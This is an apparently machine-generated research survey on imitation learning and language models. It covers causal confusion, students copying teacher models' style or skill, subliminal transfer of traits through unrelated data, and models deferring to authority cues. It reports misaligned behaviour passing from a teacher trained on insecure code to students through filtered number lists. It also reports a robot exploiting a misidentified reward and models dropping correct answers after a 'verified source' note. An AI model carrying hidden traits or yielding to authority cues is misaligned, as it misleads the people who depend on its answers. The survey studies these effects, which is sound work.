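*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) found that a policy trained on Pong relied on the score displayed on the screen. The paper's method first groups parts of the image that look alike, such as the paddles or the digits of the score, then hides whole groups at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. The researchers tested it on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and human play 100%, the mean score rose from 73% to 106%, but the median rose only from 44% to 51%, so a few games account for much of the gain. In a driving simulator,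 the success rate rose from 43% to 70% on trips with one turn, and from 18% to 30% in general navigation with moving obstacles.

Records of where people look while performing a task can also show a system what matters. In *GABRIL* (2025), adding these records to the object-hiding method improved the method's results.

### Whether more data removes the fault

More data can help a policy learn the cause of an action only if the correlate sometimes fails in the data. Over a hundred drives like the one in the example, the copying policy would still be 96% accurate. But those drives would contain 400 changes of action instead of four, and a system that learned to use the pedestrian could get those right as well, so training would have a better chance of finding the cause. If the correlate never fails, even a million drives contain nothing that favours the cause over the correlate.

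Recent work on robots fits this distinction fairly well. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different lengths of history. These policies produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. On a task of fitting a square part onto a peg, longer histories hurt performance with 50 demonstrations, but the drop was no longer statistically significant with 200. The type of network also mattered, and one common type often failed with long histories even with more data.

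For one type of network trained on only 50 demonstrations, longer histories were still associated with lower error on new recordings but less success at the task, an old warning sign of causal confusion. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting and distributional shift, but they trained each policy only once and didn't test directly for causal confusion.

Teaching a policy to ignore the past isn't a general cure, because modern policies can also have the opposite fault. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that an older type of policy still copied its past actions too much, while diffusion policies used them too little. Their remedy trains the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, nearly the reverse of what Wen and colleagues did. Agarwal and colleagues found that another part of the method,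 keeping the image-processing network fixed, also contributed to its success.

### Why variety helps only if it breaks the correlation

The largest open collection of robot demonstrations has more than a million episodes, but many groups collected them, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different part of the collection. They seem to have chosen the task by how the scene looked and ignored the instruction.

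Xing and colleagues work out how strongly camera viewpoint and task are connected when a collection consists of two equally large datasets with no viewpoint or task in common. If the two are unrelated within each dataset, the strength of the connection, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the strength falls to a third. The viewpoint still reveals which four tasks are possible, so variety within the datasets weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it.

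They also tested π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. It succeeded 20% of the time and often did the wrong task. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. These demonstrations showed that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task, even though none showed the original tasks from the swapped viewpoints.

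More variety in the training data can make a policy generalize worse. When the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten but each task had its own viewpoint, another policy's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. Stopping a policy from using the viewpoint as a shortcut isn't enough either. As the data became more varied, policies stopped following the viewpoint before they started succeeding at the task.

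Removing data can also break a correlation. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each movement usually appeared with a certain background colour. After the researchers removed demonstrations that paired the horizontal pull with a white background, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

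### Whether practice removes the fault

Practice can reveal that a system's shortcut doesn't work. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested this in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, using traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. A planner trained by imitation reached the original destination in 51% of scenes. When the researchers set new destinations that required, for example, turning left where the original driver had gone straight, the planner reached them 31% of the time, even though it could use whichever of its predicted paths came closest to the goal.

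Adding reinforcement learning in a simulator raised the share of new destinations reached to 50%. The car got stuck less often, but it collided in 22% of scenes, up from 16%, and left the road in 27%, up from 9%. The reinforcement-learning part also received the destination as an input, so some of the improvement may come from knowing where to go. Reinforcement learning without imitation reached only 4% of the new destinations.

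Learning from practice has the same weakness as learning from data if the correlate never fails during practice. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the example of the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. Systems trained on it by reinforcement learning can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin, even though their reward was correct.

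### Rewards learned from preferences

Reward models learned from people's preferences can be confused in the same way. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied them in simulated robots. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards a reward model gives to two attempts at a task, the probability that someone prefers B is

P(B preferred) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

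Training adjusts the reward model r to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Tien and colleagues produced 52,326 preferences per task from a known true reward, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

| Task | New pairs the reward model ranked correctly | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
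|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts in the training data brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of keeping it close to the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head. This behaviour scored 277 on the learned reward, while correct feeding scored only 124.

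These preferences contained no human bias, so reward models can learn correlates instead of causes even when the raters are perfect. Random errors in the preferences made the robots do worse, even when the reward model stayed accurate on new pairs. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot in the reaching task. In the scratching task, more data, a larger reward model and fewer irrelevant inputs did not help enough. Performance improved greatly only with an added input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

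If a chatbot's reward model had learned to favour confident answers, further training could make the chatbot sound more confident than any answer the raters saw.

### What carries over to text

Training also rewards language models, as behavioural cloners, for using anything that predicts the text well, whether or not it influenced the writer. But a status marker can act like the brake light only where status and behaviour vary together in the training text. Suppose surgeons sign half of all answers about a drug, and advise stopping it in 90% of their answers, while other writers do so in 10% of theirs. The signature then provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to predict the advice. It would provide nothing if both groups gave the same advice equally often, or if surgeons had signed every answer, because the marker would then never vary.

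A porter's signature would be just as useful as a surgeon's if porters' advice differed as sharply from everyone else's.

A model can learn the cause of an action even when a correlate is strong. Perhaps the surgeons say to stop because most of their patients are about to have an operation. If the text includes enough surgeons answering patients who aren't, and enough other people answering patients who are, the model can learn that the advice depends on the operation rather than the signature. It is more likely to mistake the correlate for the cause when such cases are rare.

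The closest parallel is with status deference, because the brake light is an input that triggers a behaviour, as a professor's name might trigger agreement. The driving and robot experiments provide much less evidence about status display, because the car that relied on the brake light didn't add useless flourishes to its driving.

Like the car, a language model has to react to its own behaviour, since each word it writes becomes part of the text it continues. After a confident opening, it may keep sounding confident because confident text usually continues that way, even when it reaches a part of the subject it knows little about. That would resemble the copycat problem, but we can't learn from experiments on robots how often it happens.

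The third-object experiment suggests a way to test whether a correlation in the training text causes deference. A researcher could train one model on text in which surgeons and porters give different advice about a drug, and a second model on the same text plus examples in which both groups give the same advice about other drugs. If the second model relies less on signatures when it answers questions about the first drug, the correlation caused at least part of the deference.

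## Do language models trained on another model's answers learn its style or its skill?

A language model trained on another model's answers usually learns that model's style easily. Whether it also learns the skill depends on what the examples cover and what it could already do. These experiments are a good test of the first view, that imitators copy the signs of competence before the abilities behind it, because researchers know exactly which model was the demonstrator and can measure both style and accuracy. Researchers usually call the demonstrator the teacher and the imitator the student.

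### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers from the internet and trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on them. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

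The students did much worse on tests where questions have right answers. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before imitation | After imitating ChatGPT broadly | After imitating ChatGPT on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both students less accurate. Training them instead on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote for this one task closed 36% of the accuracy gap with ChatGPT for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one.

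Meanwhile, the students trained on broad data came to write almost exactly like ChatGPT. Before training, the student used a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% of cases in which a second ChatGPT answer also used a list. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

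Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of imitation data, roughly a thousandth of the amount used in the students' pretraining. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and tens of thousands of conversations on a wide range of subjects can't replace that. But the conversations all share a tone and layout, so the student gets many examples of both.

Part of the drop from 17 to 10 may be an artefact of the test, which accepts only exact matches to the expected answer. A student that has learned to chat might write a full sentence when the expected answer is "1988". Gudibande and colleagues suspect a clash between conversational training and the tests. But the broad students also didn't improve on tests of coding and general knowledge, so answer format is probably not the whole explanation.

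The student learned ChatGPT's authoritative tone faster than its use of lists. GPT-4 judged 57% of the untrained student's answers to be authoritative in tone. After 20 million tokens, 99% were, as many as ChatGPT's, while the use of lists had moved only about halfway to ChatGPT's level. This doesn't establish the strong version of the first view, on which imitators learn status markers before other equally common features, because these two features aren't equally common. ChatGPT sounds authoritative in nearly every answer but uses lists in only some, and a feature that is always present is easier to learn, whether or not it has any prestige.

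### Students that learned to reason

Later student models learned skill as well as style. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, gave DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, 920 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. The student's score on the 2024 competition, which was not in the training data, rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%.

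The student also improved from 34.9% to 60.0% on a set of hard science questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. R1's 920 solutions can't have taught it much biology, so they more likely taught it a way of working. R1 tries an approach, expresses doubt, checks it and sometimes starts again, often using words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The base model hardly ever used these words when solving problems, but the student used them about as readily as R1 did.

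These are marks of hesitation, which people don't usually associate with high status. If student models favored status markers, they should have copied ChatGPT's assured tone more readily than R1's hesitation. Nobody has compared the two under equal conditions, but students picked up both, as we would expect if they learn whatever their teacher does often.

### What ten examples can teach

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned a lot of mathematics, on ten worked solutions for each of five mathematics tests. They then repeated the experiment with solutions they had damaged in various ways.

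| Ten training examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 |
| Worked solutions with correct answers | 64.0 |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Worked solutions with the steps disrupted | 52.4 |
| Worked solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Correct answers without any steps | 8.3 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers produced 94% of the improvement that training on correct ones did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the student models learned to imitate the format of a worked solution without becoming better at reasoning.

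Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, reached a similar conclusion about reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its final answer. They identified patterns of wording and structure that successful traces share, and built artificial traces that reproduced them. Student models trained on the artificial traces did about as well as those trained on traces from real reasoning models. Performance improved even when Lippmann and Yang altered the artificial traces to lead to wrong answers.

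The tests scored answers, not presentation, so a student that goes from 37.8% to 64.0% is solving more problems, even though these results seem to show that the students learned only the surface. Ten examples can't have taught it the mathematics, so it must have had most of the ability already and been failing to use it. Training on bare answers shows how a student could fail in this way, because it learns to answer immediately without working anything out. The score of the student trained like this fell to 8.3%.

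This fits the second view, that training a model to sound like an expert also brings out any expertise it already has. That view can also explain why ChatGPT's students failed, since they had never learned many of the facts that ChatGPT knew. Yang and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the student in roughly this way, since weak models couldn't use the worked solutions and strong ones had less to gain from them.

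The content of the examples still mattered somewhat. A wrong final answer is fairly mild damage, because the solution may still contain several good steps. Disrupting the steps themselves lowered the students' scores by 12 points on average. On one of the five tests, the student trained on mismatched solutions scored lower than it did with no training (48.4% against 54.2%).

### When a marker is also a cause

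Copying a hunter's charm doesn't make a boy hunt better, but copying a word can change what a language model does next, because everything it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next word. If "wait" is usually followed by a check in the training text, a model that writes "wait" is more likely to check its work. A student model might copy the word only because its teacher used it often, and start checking its work as a result.

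Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a student's first attempt at a hard problem is right 60% of the time. Writing "wait" leads to a check that corrects half of the wrong attempts but spoils 5% of the right ones. Its accuracy is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

On easy problems, where the first attempt is right 95% of the time, the same habit of checking lowers accuracy to about 93%. With these numbers, checking helps only when the first attempt is right less than about 91% of the time. A student that has learned to write "wait" everywhere will therefore gain on hard problems and may lose a little on easy ones.

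Hu, Lu and colleagues tested whether words typical of R1 matter by preventing their student model from writing "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "alternatively", "but" and others. The student's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 52.9% to 38.0%, while its score on an easier set of problems fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. Its answers also contained fewer self-checks. GPT-4o counted 8.0 per answer on the 2025 AIME before the ban and 4.8 after it.

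This is fairly good evidence that the words help produce the checks. A comparison in which the student lost equally common words unrelated to checking would make the evidence stronger, since losing a word as common as "but" would make anyone's writing awkward.

The student had learned more than the words, however. Even with the ban, it did far better than the base model and found other ways to express doubt. In one solution, it switched to Chinese whenever it questioned what it had just written. We would not expect this from a student that had learned only to insert "wait" at intervals.

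*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* looked for internal changes in distilled models. It found features that correspond to self-correction and to verifying a calculation, and the directions of the reasoning features differed considerably from those in the base models. This suggests that distillation changes more than vocabulary, although a feature that seems to represent checking may partly respond to the words that accompany it.

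Readers therefore can't tell from a text alone which of its features only mark a good answer and which help produce one. The word "wait" might be an empty habit in one model but help another reason. To find out, researchers have to remove or add the word and see whether the answers change. The same applies to an expert's writing habits. For example, defining terms before using them may make an answer look professional, and may also improve the rest of it.

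### Copying how long the teacher thinks

A student model can also copy how much its teacher reasons without learning when reasoning is needed. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in 14 models in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The title's first phrase is a Chinese idiom about a man who goes to the city of Handan to learn its elegant way of walking, fails, and forgets how he used to walk.

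Hu, Peng and colleagues tested whether models write more on the problems that take people longer to solve. They compared human solution times with the number of reasoning tokens each model used, in six kinds of task from arithmetic to everyday judgments about causes. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for six students distilled from R1, and 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same six models, which had not learned from R1. The students' overall distribution of reasoning lengths had become similar to R1's, but they wrote more on different problems than R1 did.

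Hu, Peng and colleagues summarise the change as a law: students inflate their starting models' output by a factor of about 2.44, regardless of difficulty. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They estimated the factor from the average number of tokens divided by accuracy, not from length alone. A constant factor also couldn't explain the fall in the correlation, because they correlated the logarithms of length and time, and

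log(2.44 × length) = log 2.44 + log(length)

If the students had made every answer 2.44 times as long, their correlation would still have been 0.53, because multiplying every length by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. They must have lengthened some answers much more than others, in a way that had little to do with how hard people found the problems.

The students still became more accurate, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7% for the ordinary versions. The gain was largest on syllogisms (from 83.9% to 96.4%) and small on everyday causal judgments (from 64.8% to 67.1%). The students therefore learned some of R1's skill as well as its long-windedness. Their lower correlation is better evidence of wasted effort than of lost skill, because a model can reason well without finding the same problems hard as people do.

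Hu, Peng and colleagues blame the training method. R1 learned through reinforcement learning, which reinforced long reasoning when it led to correct answers. Its students learned to predict every token of R1's reasoning, the padding as well as the crucial steps. This explanation is plausible, but R1 is also far larger than any of its students. Separating the effects of size and training method would require comparing the students with models of the same size that learned through reinforcement learning.

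### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Better solutions don't always make better students, so students must learn from more than the quality of the reasoning. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) compared training small models in mathematics on solutions that a stronger model wrote or polished with training them on their own successful solutions. Reward models scored the polished solutions higher, but the small models learned more from their own.

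The stronger model had changed the style of the solutions as well as repairing their logic. When the researchers had it fix the mistakes but keep the small model's own way of solving problems, the small models did as well as those that had learned from their own solutions, or better. An unfamiliar style is apparently harder for a small model to learn, and that difficulty can outweigh the benefit of better reasoning.

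Yang and colleagues also found that when there were few examples, a teacher's similarity to the student mattered more than its strength. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, changed how a teacher wrote while leaving most of its answers correct. This typically lowered students' accuracy on two mathematics tests by roughly 6% to 12%. When another model rewrote the altered solutions in a plain, consistent style, the drop largely disappeared. Some alterations changed the course of the reasoning as well as the wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

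These findings fit poorly with any simple rule that student models copy impressive teachers. The students learned less from the polished solutions, even though a judge of quality would have preferred them. A developer can train a student to copy a prestigious teacher's style, but the student may then reason less well than it would have in its own style.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

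Students can also acquire traits that no reader would find in the teacher's text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded everything except properly formatted numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model that had received no instruction about owls produced no such change. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

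Worse traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. They then had it write lists of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Students trained on the misaligned model's correct, innocent-looking solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

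A toy model shows how this is possible. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, u and v, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is u, and its tendency to write the digit 7 is u + v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1, which also makes it write more 7s. Training a student from the same starting point to write as many 7s raises u and v equally, to 0.5 each. The student's training data never mentioned owls, but its preference for them is now half as strong as the teacher's. In a model with a different internal arrangement, the tendency to write 7s might not depend on u, and the student would then learn to write 7s without gaining a preference for owls.

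Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the simplest case, let Δ be a small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J describe how the outputs on the unrelated data respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

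Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and almost always moves at least slightly towards it. The result covers a single small step from a shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

The shared starting point also matters in practice. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed reliably only between copies of the same model, or between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences did not transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. The preference also didn't appear when Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's numbers in the prompt instead of training on them.

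Researchers have since disagreed about how strict these conditions are. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In their experiments with Qwen and Gemma models, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

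Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training a whole model, although a very small one with 160 million parameters, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of training data, only 19% of students did, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

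The signal may also be less hidden than the name suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in their smallest models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. A statistician could in principle find this frequency pattern, but nobody could tell from it that the teacher liked elephants.

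Skill can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, and it reached 95.2% accuracy. They then trained a student model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to general requests, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

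Their harder experiment used a skill that the student couldn't have had already. The teacher learned to imitate a small, randomly generated network that turns four numbers into four others. The student trained on unrelated words and answers, and learned part of the rule. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. But this worked only when the student could see the probabilities that the teacher gave to many possible next words. A student that saw only the words the teacher chose learned the format but not the skill. It always replied with four numbers, as the task required, but its predictions were no better than guessing the average every time.

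Subliminal learning shows that students can copy more than what is visible in their teacher's text. It doesn't show that they prefer causes of success to markers of it, since a love of owls, like a hunter's charm, doesn't improve performance. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did, for example when the teacher favoured one colour and the student came to favour another.

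Nobody seems to have tested whether deference to status can pass from one model to another this way. A researcher could train a teacher model to side with professors, have it write lists of numbers, and see whether a student model trained on those lists begins to do the same. If it does, a developer who trains each generation of models on the last one's answers could pass on deference to status even after removing every title and affiliation from the data.

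## Do status cues outweigh content when a language model judges?

A one-line note crediting a wrong answer to a "verified source" makes most language models abandon a correct answer. A famous university's name on a research paper changes the score a model gives the paper by only about 1%. Status cues can outweigh content, but they seem to do so mainly when the content is a bare answer that the model can't check. Most experiments on status deference change only the source, which can't by itself show whether the source mattered too much.

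### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers each. They then repeated the questions with a note at the top that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. OLMo-3.1, for example, first answered that humans have 24 ribs, but answered 22 when the note was added.

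| Model | Correct without a note (%) | Correct answers that the note reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 46.8 | 82.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.1 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.0 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1 | 44.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.9 | 0.6 |

The note almost never reversed Gemini-3.1-Pro's answers, though the researchers' software could read only about 77% of its responses. Gemini also answered the most questions correctly without the note, but that can't be the whole explanation. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 answered about equally many correctly, yet the note reversed twice as many of Grok's answers as GPT's.

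Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note for the five models whose internal workings they could inspect. The hedged note read "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y", the assertive note read "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y", and the strongest note cited the verified source. All five models reversed the fewest answers after the hedged note and the most after the note citing the verified source. Gemma-4 gave wrong answers about 13% of the time after the hedged note, 21% after the assertive one and 67% after the one citing the verified source.

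This gradient of authority is also partly a gradient of certainty. "Might be" expresses doubt, so a careful reader would discount the weakest note regardless of who wrote it.

### When following the note would be sensible

As in the earlier example from Bayes' rule, a learner should switch to a source's answer when the source's accuracy is higher than the learner's confidence in its own answer. Qwen3.5 got 75% of the questions right by itself. If its confidence matched its accuracy, it would benefit on average from following any source that is right more than 75% of the time, and "verified" suggests a source at least that good. OLMo-3.1 did worse than a coin toss, so many of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and giving those up is not much of a mistake.

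Deference by Grok-4.20 and Gemma-4 is harder to justify, because it would make sense only if the source were right more than 90% of the time. Even so, an average can hide differences between questions. A model may be certain of its answer about ribs and unsure of its answer about moths, and it would be sensible to give up only the answer about moths.

The endorsement had less effect in a more realistic position. When Kumar and Chopra put it in a retrieved document, the kind of text a search tool passes to a model, Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 41% of the time, compared with 85% for the note. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 70% and 98%.

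### A source compared with a user who claims expertise

Kumar and Chopra also had the user endorse the wrong answer, with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". This influenced most models much less than the source note did. The source note raised GPT-OSS's share of wrong answers by 79.3 percentage points, and the user's claim raised it by 20.8. For Grok-4.20, the increases were 79.6 and 0.8 points, and GPT-5.4 made slightly fewer errors after the user's claim than with no claim. But OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and the user's effect on Qwen3.5 was 85% as large as the source's.

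Developers train models not to give in to users, which may explain much of the difference. The two cues also differ because anyone can claim to be an expert, while "verified" implies that somebody else has checked the source. That makes "verified" more like a second-order cue.

Some of the gap also comes from wording, since the user was only "pretty sure". In a later test, the prompt named the speaker, either a verified expert source or the user, and then quoted the same unhedged statement. The gap between source and user fell from 86.5 to 50.0 points in GPT-OSS and from 34.8 to 20.1 in Qwen3.5. This version also dropped the user's claim of expertise, which should have widened the gap, so the original wording probably contributed a good deal.

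### Looking for authority inside the model

While a model reads a prompt, its internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. Kumar and Chopra averaged this activity over many prompts with a source's endorsement and over the same prompts without one. The difference between the averages gives a direction v, scaled to have length 1. They could then remove that direction from the model's activity:

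h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). This removes the part of the model's activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

The researchers computed one direction from source notes and another from users' claims, removed each in turn, and measured the change in how often the model followed a wrong endorsement.

| Model | Direction removed | Change after a source's note (points) | Change after a user's claim (points) |
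|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to stop models from following sources. Training a model to defer less to its users may therefore leave its deference to sources mostly intact. The reverse did not hold in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

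The two directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes that somebody has endorsed an answer and a small remainder encodes who, but they haven't tested this interpretation separately. In a related experiment, they shifted the model's activity from the source pattern towards the user pattern without changing the prompt, which closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two.

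Adding a direction for endorsement to prompts that contained no note reversed 58.8% of correct answers in OLMo-3.1 and 16.1% in Qwen3.5, while random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about authority. Nobody had endorsed either option, so it isn't clear why a signal of endorsement should favour the wrong one. Perhaps the direction makes the model abandon its first choice, which turns a correct answer into a wrong one when there are only two options.

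Removing the endorsement direction also reduces the wrong answers that some models give after misleading notes. It cut Qwen3.5's from 42.7% to 5.2%, but GPT-OSS's only from 59.9% to 44.0%, and it hardly affected Gemma-4. Kumar and Chopra found no loss of accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics tests, although the tests were small enough to miss a loss of 6 to 14 points. They didn't check whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, so removing the direction may have corrected a bias or may just have stopped the models from using evidence.

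### Students, residents and physicians

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added a line such as "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]", varying the persona's rank and keeping the rest of the sentence the same. Each field had personas of four ranks, and each persona endorsed the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another.

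The results were clearest for a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, which got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right with no endorsement.

| Endorser | Change in accuracy when the endorser was right (points) | Change when the endorser was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
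| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The physician's mistakes did great damage, and the model also became more confident when it made them. But the physician's correct answers helped slightly more than the mistakes hurt. If p is the share of questions on which the physician is right, listening to the physician raises the model's accuracy whenever

0.381p > 0.356(1 − p)

which means whenever p is above about 0.48. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model would reach about 85%. It would do better still to copy the physician every time, so with a physician that good, this model arguably deferred too little.

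The students' row is stranger because a first-year student's correct answer made the model less accurate, as if the student's choice counted as evidence against that option. That would make sense only if first-year students did worse than chance.

All of these results need some caution because Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters, without letting it write out any reasoning. Several models did little better than guessing under these conditions, including one designed to reason at length, which got about 26% on the medical questions. A model that is close to guessing could be expected to follow almost anyone's hint. Something else also affected the scores, because a wrong hint from a high-school student raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on algebra from 29.5% to 48.0%. A professor's wrong hint raised it only to 40.9%, so rank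 still made a difference, but the score without a hint probably understates what the model can do.

Mammen and colleagues also looked for expertise inside the models without using titles. They wrote the same correct answers in the styles of a professor and a high-school student, and took the difference in internal activity. Subtracting this difference made a model less likely to follow a labelled expert who was wrong. The model therefore seems to represent sounding like an expert and having an expert's title in partly similar ways. If so, a writer with no credentials might still attract deference by writing in a confident style.

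### Governments, newspapers and strangers

When a model has to choose between two contradictory sources, it usually prefers institutions to individuals. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open models and 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional entities such as people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The sources were fictional too, so the models couldn't rely on what they knew about any real newspaper.

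A model may prefer one answer for reasons unrelated to the source, so Schuster and colleagues measured how much its preference changed when they named the sources:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

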